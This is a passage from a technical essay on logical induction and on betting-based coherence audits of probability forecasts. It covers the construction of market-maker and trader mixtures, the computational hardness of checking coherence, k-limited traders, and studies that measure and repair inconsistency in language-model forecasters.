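The phrase "again and again" allows the bias to be large in between. For example, claims might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a block are true if some remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A forecaster who can't compute the digits should price every claim at 0.5. Yet after a block of a million true claims, at least 90 percent of all claims so far are true, and if the next block is false, the figure drops to 10 percent or less. A tester who measured the bias at the end of a block would find a large error in a forecaster that had done nothing wrong. The theorem guarantees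 that the bias converges to zero if an efficient program can find out how earlier selected claims turned out before the next one comes up.

The last of these theorems applies to sequences that look random to every efficient trader. For example, let the nth claim be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Each claim is either true or false, but suppose that one in ten is true, both overall and in every subsequence that an efficient rule can select. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1.

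If the price kept dropping to 0.05, a trader could buy at that price whenever it has no more than one unsettled share. A thousand shares would cost 50 and pay about 100. The trader never predicts a digit and needs to know only how often 7s occur in π. But the conclusion depends on the assumption about subsequences. If some efficient rule could find positions where 7s are more common, another trader would use it, and 0.1 would be the wrong price at those positions. Provability induction is a special case of this theorem, since theorems are true with frequency 1 in every subsequence.

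### One trader in place of the whole class

Even a long list of covered faults can't show that a class of tests misses nothing. It also doesn't show whether any prices could avoid exploitation by all the traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program whose prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. Their proof uses three procedures, TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker, to combine the whole class into a single trader and then find prices that this trader can't exploit.

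TradingFirm needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, because no method can decide for every program whether it always finishes in polynomial time. On day n, it runs each pair's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise it records an empty order. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and nothing else. The trader in place k starts on day k, so only the first n traders are active on day n.

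Some of these traders would run up unlimited losses, and a mixture containing them would too. Budgeter, the procedure that shrinks a trader's orders to fit a budget, prevents this. Suppose a trader has a budget of 5, is down by 3 in some remaining world, and could lose another 4 there with today's order. It has only 2 left to lose, so Budgeter halves the order. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader needs, TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget (1, 2, 3, and so on). If a trader's losses are limited, at least one of its copies trades at full size.

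TradingFirm then adds up all the copies, weighting the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b). There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day, a large enough budget leaves a trader's trades unchanged, so TradingFirm can combine all the copies with larger budgets into a single term. The result is an ordinary trading strategy that a program can write out.

The weights keep the total risk finite. A copy with budget b can lose at most b, so it costs the mixture at most b × 2^−(k+b). Over all k and b, these amounts add up to 2. Whatever one copy wins, the others can therefore reduce the mixture's wealth by no more than 2:

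wealth of the mixture ≥ 2^−(k+b) × wealth of the copy − 2

If the copy's wealth grows without limit, so does the mixture's. The mixture therefore exploits any prices that some efficient trader exploits, so defeating the mixture is enough to defeat the whole class.

### Prices at which the mixture gains almost nothing

MarketMaker takes the mixture's strategy for the day, which is a formula that depends on prices not yet set. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that there are prices at which the mixture can't gain in any world. These ideal prices may be irrational, and a program can't always write them down exactly. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the mixture gains at most 2^−n on day n in every possible world. The search succeeds because, by continuity, rational prices close enough to the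 ideal ones meet this bound.

Each day, TradingFirm uses the prices so far to work out the mixture's strategy, and MarketMaker responds with prices that limit the mixture's gain to at most 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, and so on. The mixture's total gain therefore always stays below 1. If some efficient trader exploited these prices, the mixture would also exploit them, and its gains would grow without limit. So no efficient trader exploits the prices, and the sequence of prices is a logical inductor.

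The proof is short because it doesn't depend on what any individual trader tests, such as whether it looks for mispriced elections or for 7s in π. The coverage theorems all apply to these prices simply because the relevant traders are on the list.

### What the mixture costs

The mixture is complete, but it is very insensitive. For example, the copy of the trader in place 40 with a budget of 10 has a weight of 2^−50. The formula above guarantees that the mixture is ahead by 1 only once this copy has won 3 × 2^50, or about 3.4 × 10^15. The same number limits what the copy can win from MarketMaker's prices, so "no exploitation" here means only that a trader who risks 10 can't win more than that.

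Weights that fall more slowly would help. The argument only requires positive, computable weights that keep the total risk finite, so 1/(k(k+1)) could replace 2^−k, and the total risk would still be 2.

| Place on the list (k) | Budget (b) | Winnings needed with 2^−k | Winnings needed with 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 million | 340,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 5 million |
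| 100 | 10 | 3.9 × 10^33 | 31 million |

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also keeps only finitely many hypotheses active at a time. In one of its examples, a hypothesis's allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of its position on the list.

No choice of weights removes the problem, because the weights must divide a finite amount of risk among infinitely many traders. Place 40 is also very early. About two million programs are at most 20 bits long, which is less than three typed characters, so even a moderately sophisticated trader would probably come far later.

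The computing demands are just as high. To apply a cap, Budgeter checks the trader's worth under every combination of truth values that the published sentences still allow. Fifty independent sentences have more than 10^15 combinations. MarketMaker's search for prices is slower still. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use.

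Some of this computation is unavoidable. Suppose a polynomial-time program could compute a logical inductor's prices. A trader could run the same program to find today's price for the sentence "My price today is below 0.5", and so determine whether the sentence is true. It could then place a fixed order to buy one share if the sentence is true or sell one if it is false. The ban on abrupt strategies would not prevent this, since a fixed order does not depend on the price. The trader would gain at least 0.5 each time, and by waiting for each bet to settle before making another, it would exploit the market. Prices that pass every polynomial-time test must therefore take more than polynomial time to compute, so an efficient model can't pass the whole class if the tests include questions about its own answers.

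### Exhaustive relative to what

The class is exhaustive only relative to several choices. The most visible is polynomial time, though Garrabrant and colleagues call it "not crucial to the definition" in their 2017 summary. The construction would work equally well with traders limited to linear time, whose running time grows only in proportion to n, but the criterion would be weaker because the market could forever misprice a pattern that takes n² steps to write out. The class also can't be enlarged to include every computable trader. No program's beliefs could pass all of those tests, because a trader could always calculate a computable market's prices in advance and beat it with the same sentence about its own price.

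The form of the strategies is another choice. Garrabrant and colleagues mention several alternatives to their own, such as traders whose orders are piecewise-linear functions of the prices. In another variation, traders see only true-or-false answers sampled with the stated probabilities, not the prices themselves. This is closer to testing a model that gives answers but no probabilities. Each variation would need its own proofs of coverage.

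The theorems also apply only to patterns that go on forever and that an efficient program can list, so they don't rule out isolated mistakes. If somebody ruins all of a logical inductor's prices for a single day, it is still a logical inductor. The theorems don't set a deadline by which the prices must reflect a pattern.

Logical inductors do not meet all seventeen demands. They are not efficient, and they do not decide which questions deserve more thought. They also fail to meet a demand that Gaifman proposed in 1964, that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim should approach certainty about it. For the slow program, the price of each instance on its day approaches 1. But the axioms do not prove the general claim that the output is always 0, 1 or 2, so its price must settle below 1. If it approached 1, the market would lose to a trader that sold one share of the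 claim at a price above 1/2, one above 3/4, one above 7/8, and so on, risking less on each. Whether this caution is a fault is debatable, but no trader in the class penalizes it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's demand together with openness about unproved claims and even a weak form of coherence.

Finally, coverage depends on the deductive process, because the process determines which worlds remain and therefore which traders have made a profit. For example, Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute Goodstein's theorem, a statement about certain sequences of whole numbers, but set theory proves it. The theorem's price must settle below 1 if the process publishes the theorems of Peano arithmetic, but must approach 1 if it publishes what set theory proves about whole numbers, so no market can satisfy both criteria. An auditor must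 similarly decide what counts as settled, and prices that can't be exploited under one decision can be exploitable under another.

In the construction, MarketMaker sees the mixture's strategy first and then chooses prices to defeat it, whereas an auditor starts with prices from a model that someone else has trained and has to find a strategy that defeats them. In their existence proof, Garrabrant and colleagues run TradingFirm only against prices that MarketMaker has chosen to keep the firm's gains below 1. TradingFirm could in principle trade against any sequence of prices, and the inequality for its wealth would still hold. But the auditor would have to supply new prices every day, and might have to wait for a trader to win quadrillions before the mixture showed a profit.

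## Traders who may combine only a few claims

An auditor with a finished model and a finite set of queries can compute the most profitable sure bet directly, without waiting for a trader to grow rich, if they can list the outcomes that logic allows. That list can be extremely long, so a practical bettor often has to work with only a few claims at a time and therefore misses some contradictions.

### The best bet against a fixed query set

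Andrews and Sarkar set the problem up as a table with a row for each claim and a column for each possible outcome. An entry is 1 if the claim is true in that outcome and 0 if it is false. Worlds that agree on every claim in the set share a column, because no bet on those claims can tell them apart. In their study of stock returns, the claims concern z, a share's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60. Three of the claims give this table:

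| Claim | Stated probability | z outside −1 to 1 | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z is from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z is from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let pᵢ be the model's probability for claim i, let Mᵢⱼ be the table's entry for claim i in outcome j, and let bᵢ be the number of shares of claim i that the bettor buys, with a negative number for a sale. In outcome j the bettor gains

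b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ)

The bettor chooses stakes to maximize the smallest of these gains over all outcomes. The total stake |b₁| + … + |bₙ| may not exceed 1, because otherwise a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling every stake. The maximum under this limit is the guaranteed profit. Every p and M is a known number, so the gains are linear in the stakes and the search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of rows and columns.

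In the table, the model gave the two narrow ranges 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave the range that combines them 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a share in each narrow range and sells a third of a share in the wide one. The payouts cancel in all three columns, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or 0.0111 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar chose a particularly incoherent set of answers for this example. The full set had 14 claims, and the best portfolio used only these three.

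### A sure profit is also a distance

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from being coherent. It equals the smallest amount such that changing each probability by at most that amount can make the whole list coherent. In the example, adding 0.0111 to the probability of each narrow range and subtracting 0.0111 from that of the wide one makes the list coherent, and no set of changes that are all smaller than 0.0111 would.

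One half of this result needs only arithmetic. Suppose some coherent list is within 0.0111 of every stated price. Trading at the coherent prices would give the bettor an average profit of zero under the matching distribution. The stated prices are better for the bettor by at most 0.0111 per share, so with a total stake of 1 the average profit is at most 0.0111. A sure profit can't exceed the average, so it is also at most 0.0111.

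The other half uses the minimax theorem from game theory. An opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the bettor's payoff is the average gain under it. The theorem guarantees that the bettor can secure as much by choosing stakes first as by choosing them after seeing the distribution. A bettor who has seen the distribution would put the whole stake on the single claim with the largest gap between its stated price and its probability under the distribution. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance.

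This makes small profits easier to judge. Andrews and Sarkar asked for answers to four decimal places. Rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005, so it can create a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005 against a forecaster whose unrounded probabilities are coherent.

The distance also depends on what the auditor treats as settled. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, although each gene is present in just 60 percent of patients. The frequencies of any two genes are consistent with the hypothesis, but all three together are not, because patients have 1.8 of the genes on average and the hypothesis requires at least 2. If the hypothesis is a set of claims that the forecaster has priced at 1, the guaranteed profit is 1/30 per unit staked, since the nearest coherent forecast spreads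 the correction over all six prices. If the auditor treats the hypothesis as established and deletes the outcomes that violate it, only the gene prices can move, and the profit doubles to 1/15.

### Larger sets and the choice between them

If any combination of bets on the claims in a fixed query set guarantees a profit, the linear program finds the one with the largest guaranteed profit. Adding a claim to the set can never lower that profit, because the bettor can ignore the new claim.

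But many additions don't raise the profit either. If two groups of claims have no logical connection, the profit on the combined set is the larger of the two separate profits, because profit depends on the largest gap. An auditor could ask about a thousand unrelated companies and learn only how incoherent the answers are about the worst of them. Adding claims is useful when they logically connect other claims. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight claims about two stocks, each with four claims about a single stock and four joint claims about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint claims together made up one single-stock claim, so their probabilities had to add up to that claim's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint claims were parts of different single-stock claims, and profits were lower on average.

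The tester therefore still has to choose a query set, and the number of choices grows quickly. A set of 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 sets of five. The model only has to give 100 answers, because the checks can reuse them. One linear program over all 100 claims would cover every smaller set, but its table could need 2^100 columns, about 10^30.

### Why the full check is hard

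No efficient algorithm can remove this obstacle in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proved that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. "Yes" answers to an NP-complete problem are easy to verify, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them, and an efficient method for one such problem would give efficient methods for all of them. Here "yes" answers are easy to verify because coherent prices for 100 claims always fit some distribution over at most 101 worlds.

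The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a question about coherence. The puzzle is to give each of a set of points one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose that, for every point, a forecaster gives probability 1/3 to each of the claims "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". The forecaster also gives probability 1 to every rule, such as "this point is not both red and green" or "these two joined points are not both red".

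If the puzzle has a solution, rotating the three colours produces two more, and a distribution with equal weight on all three solutions reproduces every price. Conversely, if the prices are coherent, some distribution reproduces them, and every world it gives weight to satisfies the rules. No point has more than one colour in any of these worlds, and each point has one colour on average across them, so each point always has exactly one and any of these worlds solves the puzzle. A fast test of coherence would therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Each claim involves at most two basic facts, and checking whether claims this simple can all be true together is easy, so the difficulty comes only from the probabilities.

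A bettor can bet against these prices by selling one share in every colour claim and two in every rule. The bettor gains 1 on a point with no colour and breaks even on a point with exactly one. On a point with two or three colours, the bettor loses on the colour claims but gains more from the broken rules. The bet therefore never loses, and it is a Dutch book exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The bet is easy to construct, but it is hard to find out whether some outcome leaves the bettor with no profit. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that, in general, finding the bettor's worst outcome is another well-known hard problem, in which each claim has a weight and the aim is to maximise the total weight of the true claims.

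Nor can an auditor write out all the necessary checks in advance. Pitowsky (1991), in *Correlation polytopes*, studied forecasts that give a probability for each of n events and for each pair of events happening together. For three events, one condition is

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − p₁₂ − p₁₃ − p₂₃ ≤ 1

where p₁₂ is the probability that events 1 and 2 both happen. Three rival candidates priced at 0.4 each violate it, with 1.2 on the left side, although they pass every check on two at a time. More events require further inequalities. Pitowsky proved that testing such a forecast is NP-complete, and concluded that deriving the complete list of inequalities is out of reach unless NP = co-NP, which most specialists doubt.

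These results concern the worst case, and many real sets are easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give an efficient method for claims that link at most two basic facts each, if the links form no closed loops. Finger describes a procedure that avoids writing out the whole table. It starts with a few columns, solves the small program, and then uses a logic solver to look for another possible outcome that would bring the forecast closer to coherence. It repeats this until the forecast is shown to be coherent or no such outcome exists.

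Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, tested a related method on data from a play-money market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The market had about 5,000 types of share and 2^63 possible outcomes. Their program moved prices towards the nearest coherent ones by repeatedly calling an integer-programming solver to find an extreme outcome. The full calculation was sometimes too slow, but once it ran fast enough, it gave more accurate forecasts than a method that enforced only a chosen list of constraints. NP-completeness therefore doesn't prove that a particular set of 100 claims can't be checked.

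### The ladder theorem

A simpler way to reduce computation is to limit the size of the portfolio. A k-limited trader may combine at most k claims. With k = 2, it can test a claim against its negation or a paraphrase. With k = 3, it can also test the conjunction "A and B" against the separate claims A and B, or test whether "X is larger than Y" and "Y is larger than Z" are consistent with "X is larger than Z".

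*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that the largest sure profit open to any k-limited trader equals the largest distance from coherence within any permitted group of k or fewer claims. The proof applies the duality result to one group at a time, since the profit of a trader who bets on only five claims depends only on those five. It follows that k-limited traders have no sure profit available if and only if every permitted group is coherent by itself.

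Such prices form a region, called a local relaxation, that contains all the coherent lists and usually some incoherent ones. As k increases, traders gain options, so the maximum profit never falls and the region never grows. When k reaches the total number of claims and every group is allowed, only the coherent lists remain. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* presents the geometry as standard and claims novelty only for the correspondence between limited traders and the levels of relaxation.

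For a fixed k, the number of groups grows no faster than the kth power of the number of claims, and the table for each group has at most 2^k columns. The whole check therefore takes polynomial time, which can still be very long. At 10,000 groups a second, a computer would check every group of five among 100 claims in about two hours, but every group of ten would take about 55 years. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reduces the number by allowing only groups that fit a known rule of inference, but the check then misses any contradiction that the rules don't describe.

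The time estimate also assumes that the auditor already knows which combinations of truth values are possible for each small group of claims. Five claims have at most 32 combinations, but deciding whether one is possible may require reasoning about many background facts. In the colouring puzzle, for example, a solver who takes the rules as settled may need to attempt the whole puzzle to learn whether two distant points can both be red.

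### A contradiction that no smaller set reveals

A k-limited trader can miss a contradiction that appears only when more than k claims are combined. Suppose five people sit around a table, each has voted yes or no, and a model is certain that every two neighbours voted differently. These five claims can't all be true, because the vote would have to change five times around the table, and the first person would end up with the opposite of their own vote. But any four of the claims can be true together, since the votes can alternate along the chain that remains when one claim is left out. A trader who can combine only four claims therefore finds nothing wrong, whichever four it picks.

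The same argument works for any odd number n of people. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use the case of three facts to show that pairwise checks can't certify that a set of claims is consistent. They also describe a more general ring in which each claim states either that two neighbours agree or that they differ. Reversing any one claim changes whether the ring is consistent, so an inconsistent ring contains no smaller inconsistent group of claims.

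The profit comes from an inequality that *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) proves. If m claims can't all be true, their probabilities add up to at most m − 1, because at least one claim must be false and so the probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. In the ring, the model prices each of the n claims at 1, so a bettor who sells one share in each collects n and pays out at most n − 1. That is a sure profit of 1 on n shares, or 1/n per unit staked. No portfolio does better, because there is a coherent forecast only 1/n away from the model's. It picks one pair at random to agree and lets all the others differ, which gives every claim a probability of 1 − 1/n.

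| People around the table (n) | Largest groups in which no trader can profit | Sure profit per unit staked, using all n claims | Equal prices that would be coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |

Checking all 75 million five-claim subsets of 100 claims would therefore not reveal a ring of seven. An auditor who looks at the whole ring can expose it just by adding up the prices, so the k-limited trader misses it only because of the limit on portfolio size.

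The incoherence that small portfolios miss can be large. Suppose there are many propositions and a much larger number of random claims, each stating that the number of true propositions among some three is odd, or that it is even. With enough claims, it is very likely that no world makes much more than half of them true. Yet every group of claims up to some fixed fraction of the total will typically be consistent, because each group has a claim involving a proposition that the group's other claims don't mention, and that proposition can be adjusted to make the claim true. If a model prices every claim at 1, no small portfolio guarantees a profit, but a bettor who sells all the claims makes a sure profit of nearly 0.5 per unit staked.

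Noise also makes contradictions in long rings hard to detect. If noise can shift each answer by up to 0.02, then by the duality result it can create a sure profit of 0.02 from coherent beliefs, or hide one of that size. An auditor who ignores profits below 0.02 will miss every ring of 51 or more claims. A model that says 0.99 instead of 1 is coherent on a ring of 101. Repeating the questions helps to separate noise from stable contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95 percent of their main model's answers were identical in all five runs, so an auditor of that model could reasonably use a much lower threshold.

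If a judge can tell whether any set of claims is consistent, an auditor can find a conflict without trying every group. He et al. split an inconsistent set in half and test each half. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the procedure narrows down one half while leaving the other unchanged, and then switches. Finding a conflict of k claims among N takes roughly k × log N questions to the judge. For five claims among 100, any method needs at least 27 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, far fewer than the 75 million possible groups of five. But the judge has to be reliable on large sets, where the problem is hardest. He et al. used language models as judges on sets of about 30 claims. In one of their two main benchmarks, every planted conflict was a pair, so success there is no evidence that a judge would notice a long ring of claims.

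### What each class of traders can see

The polynomial-time traders of logical induction have no fixed limit on the size of a portfolio. Suppose a new odd ring appears every day, with n growing from day to day, and the market always prices the claims at 1. A trader can add up the day's prices and sell shares in proportion to how far the total exceeds n − 1. It makes at least 1 per ring in every world, so its gains have no limit and it exploits the market. The profit per unit staked shrinks towards zero, but the logical induction criterion counts only total gains. For any fixed k, a k-limited trader eventually has nothing to bet on.

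Traders limited to a few claims are better than the logical induction criterion at detecting a single mistake. A trader with k = 2 can prove immediately that a model has mispriced a claim and its negation, whereas a model can lose any finite amount and still satisfy the criterion.

| Fault in the prices | k-limited traders | Polynomial-time traders |
|---|---|---|
| One contradiction among k claims or fewer | Make a sure profit | Do not exploit the prices, because the gain is finite |
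| Contradictions among more than k claims, in a new set every day | Find nothing if all the smaller groups are coherent | Exploit the prices if an efficient program can write out the bets and the gains do not shrink too fast |
| Theorems and their negations always at 0.5 until the proofs appear | Find nothing if the open cases remain possible outcomes | Exploit the prices as the proofs arrive |
| Claims at 0.05 that come true one time in ten | Find nothing | Exploit the prices if the bets keep settling |

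Even the full linear program would miss the last two faults, because the prices are coherent. Polynomial-time traders can also place a bet without knowing whether it is a Dutch book. The trader who sells colour claims and rules doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because exploitation is defined over all the remaining worlds, however long it would take to examine them. An auditor who wants a result from the linear program has to examine those worlds.

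A small k limits how many claims a trader can combine in a bet, but not the information behind the bet. If the auditor's table relies on a theorem that two claims are equivalent, a trader with k = 2 can profit from any difference in their prices, even if the proof is a thousand pages long. The model then loses because the trader has extra information, as the reasoner did against Eells's bookie. In logical induction, the deductive process determines when such a fact counts, but an auditor who uses k-limited traders has to choose which logical relations go into the table.

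## What bets against language models have found

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed that testers who can't tell whether a model's decisions are correct can still check whether those decisions are logically consistent. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent answers to one-sentence forecasting questions, even on checks as simple as comparing a claim with its negation.

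Since then, researchers have measured such inconsistencies as betting profits. Their query sets differ widely, so their results also help show which questions are worth asking.

### Ten checks scored by a market maker

Paleka and colleagues treat a forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a program that accepts any trade and adjusts its price as people buy and sell. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to r gains log r − log p if the claim is true and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The score of a query set is the largest total gain the bettor can guarantee by choosing the new prices.

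For a claim priced at p and its negation priced at q, the bettor moves the claim to some price r and the negation to 1 − r. The best r makes the total gain the same whether the claim is true or false, which gives

score = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, the bettor moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a query set as failing if it scores 0.01 or more. With prices of 0.50 and 0.51, the gap is one-tenth as large, but the score is only 0.0001, which is one-hundredth as large.

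The formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.05 for both pairs. But the market-maker score for the second pair is 0.057, more than five times the score for the first. This weighting makes sense if the difference between a 1 percent and an 11 percent risk matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 percent. It also means these scores can't be compared directly with profits per unit staked.

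To test forecasters, Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All had known answers. GPT-4o combined the questions into groups that fit the ten checks, and a language model then rejected groups whose questions were not related as intended. Each forecaster, meaning a model with a particular prompt, answered every question separately. Most forecasters answered the questions in 5,000 groups, 500 for each check.

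The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, date from 2024 and are far behind today's. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the groups from forecasting sites and 52 percent of those from news. Its average negation scores on the two sets were 0.07 and 0.08, roughly the score for giving a claim a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.75.

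Because the answers were known, Paleka and colleagues could also ask whether coherent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A positive correlation in this table means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
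|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy. They use bets on conditional claims, which return the stake if the condition is false. The negation check was a poor guide, because on news questions the forecasters with larger negation errors tended to be slightly more accurate.

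These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which share a model. Paleka and colleagues also warn that better models may be better at both forecasting and consistency. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. The consistency correlations also depend on how violations are scored. For one check on the forecasting sites, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.77 when Paleka and colleagues measured violations in standard deviations of sampling noise instead of profit.

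### An attempt to repair forecasts by arbitrage

When a bettor finds the most profitable new prices for a query set, those prices are coherent within the set. Paleka and colleagues therefore built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses these prices as corrected forecasts. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, asks the base model about both, works out where the bettor would move the prices, and returns the new price for the original question. It can also run on its own corrected answers for several rounds.

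The program does not guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, the program combines 0.5 and 0.6 into about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65, so its two answers still differ by 0.1. Further rounds are meant to shrink such gaps.

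The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the base model. The results below are for news questions, after four rounds or, in the last row, four successive corrections with new related questions. The middle three columns give average market-maker scores:

| Check used for the repair | Negation | Conditional | Average of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
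| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation almost eliminated negation errors, but it more than doubled conditional errors and made the forecasts less accurate. The share of groups that failed the check on "A and B" rose from 20 to 65 percent.

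Repairing one contradiction can easily create another. Suppose a model prices A at 0.70 and its negation at 0.50, and prices "A and B" at 0.65 and its negation at 0.25. Neither pair sums to 1, so both fail the negation check, but "A and B" is correctly priced below A. The repair lowers A to 0.60 and raises "A and B" to 0.70. Each pair now sums to 1, but "A and B" is priced above A. The program didn't prevent this because it never compared the two claims.

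The last row of the table, which covers repairs based on the expected evidence check, is more encouraging. This check compares the probability of A with an average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by how likely B is. The repairs lowered the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. However, the share of groups that failed the negation check rose from 43 to 53 percent, even though the average violation fell. Paleka and colleagues did not consider the evidence clear, and concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve either the other checks or accuracy.

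The negation result matters most to an auditor because it shows that a forecaster can become much better at one check while becoming less coherent overall. A good result on a short list of checks is therefore weak evidence about the rest. The expected evidence result suggests that gains on some checks carry over to others better, perhaps because those checks bring in information about a second event. Repairing against all ten checks at once would have taken 49 calls to a language model per question for one round, and 49⁴, or almost six million, for four rounds. Paleka and colleagues put the cost at about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

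### Later repairs and the link with accuracy

A more recent method did improve both coherence and accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. For each question, a language model wrote a negation, a set of rival outcomes and a chain of increasingly general claims. The forecaster answered them all separately. A smaller model trained to revise the forecasts then read the whole group, along with the reasoning behind each answer, and revised them.

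On 1,587 test questions, the revisions reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3 percent. They reduced violations by 82 to 90 percent, depending on the type. Comparison with other methods suggests that coherence itself contributed little to the gain in accuracy:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
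| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model that reconciles the answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent list removed every violation but improved accuracy by less than 3 percent. The trained model had a similar gain, 2.7 percent, when it couldn't see the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining evidence the forecaster found while answering different questions. Yuan and colleagues tested for the same three kinds of violation that they had trained the model to avoid, so the study doesn't show whether the gains extend to other checks.

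*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that if the true probabilities are coherent, moving a set of incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent list always reduces their total squared error, but individual forecasts can get worse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The nearest coherent list has 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.05.

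Training on outcomes can also make a model more coherent, but again unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve the forecasts of a small model, Qwen3-8B, then ran it on the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. Total arbitrage violations fell by 15 percent. They fell by 75 percent on "A and B" and by 67 percent on consequences, but rose on negation.

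### Every possible bet on a panel of stock claims

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to a whole panel of claims instead of using a list of checks. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 claims that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The study collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and many variations of the prompt.

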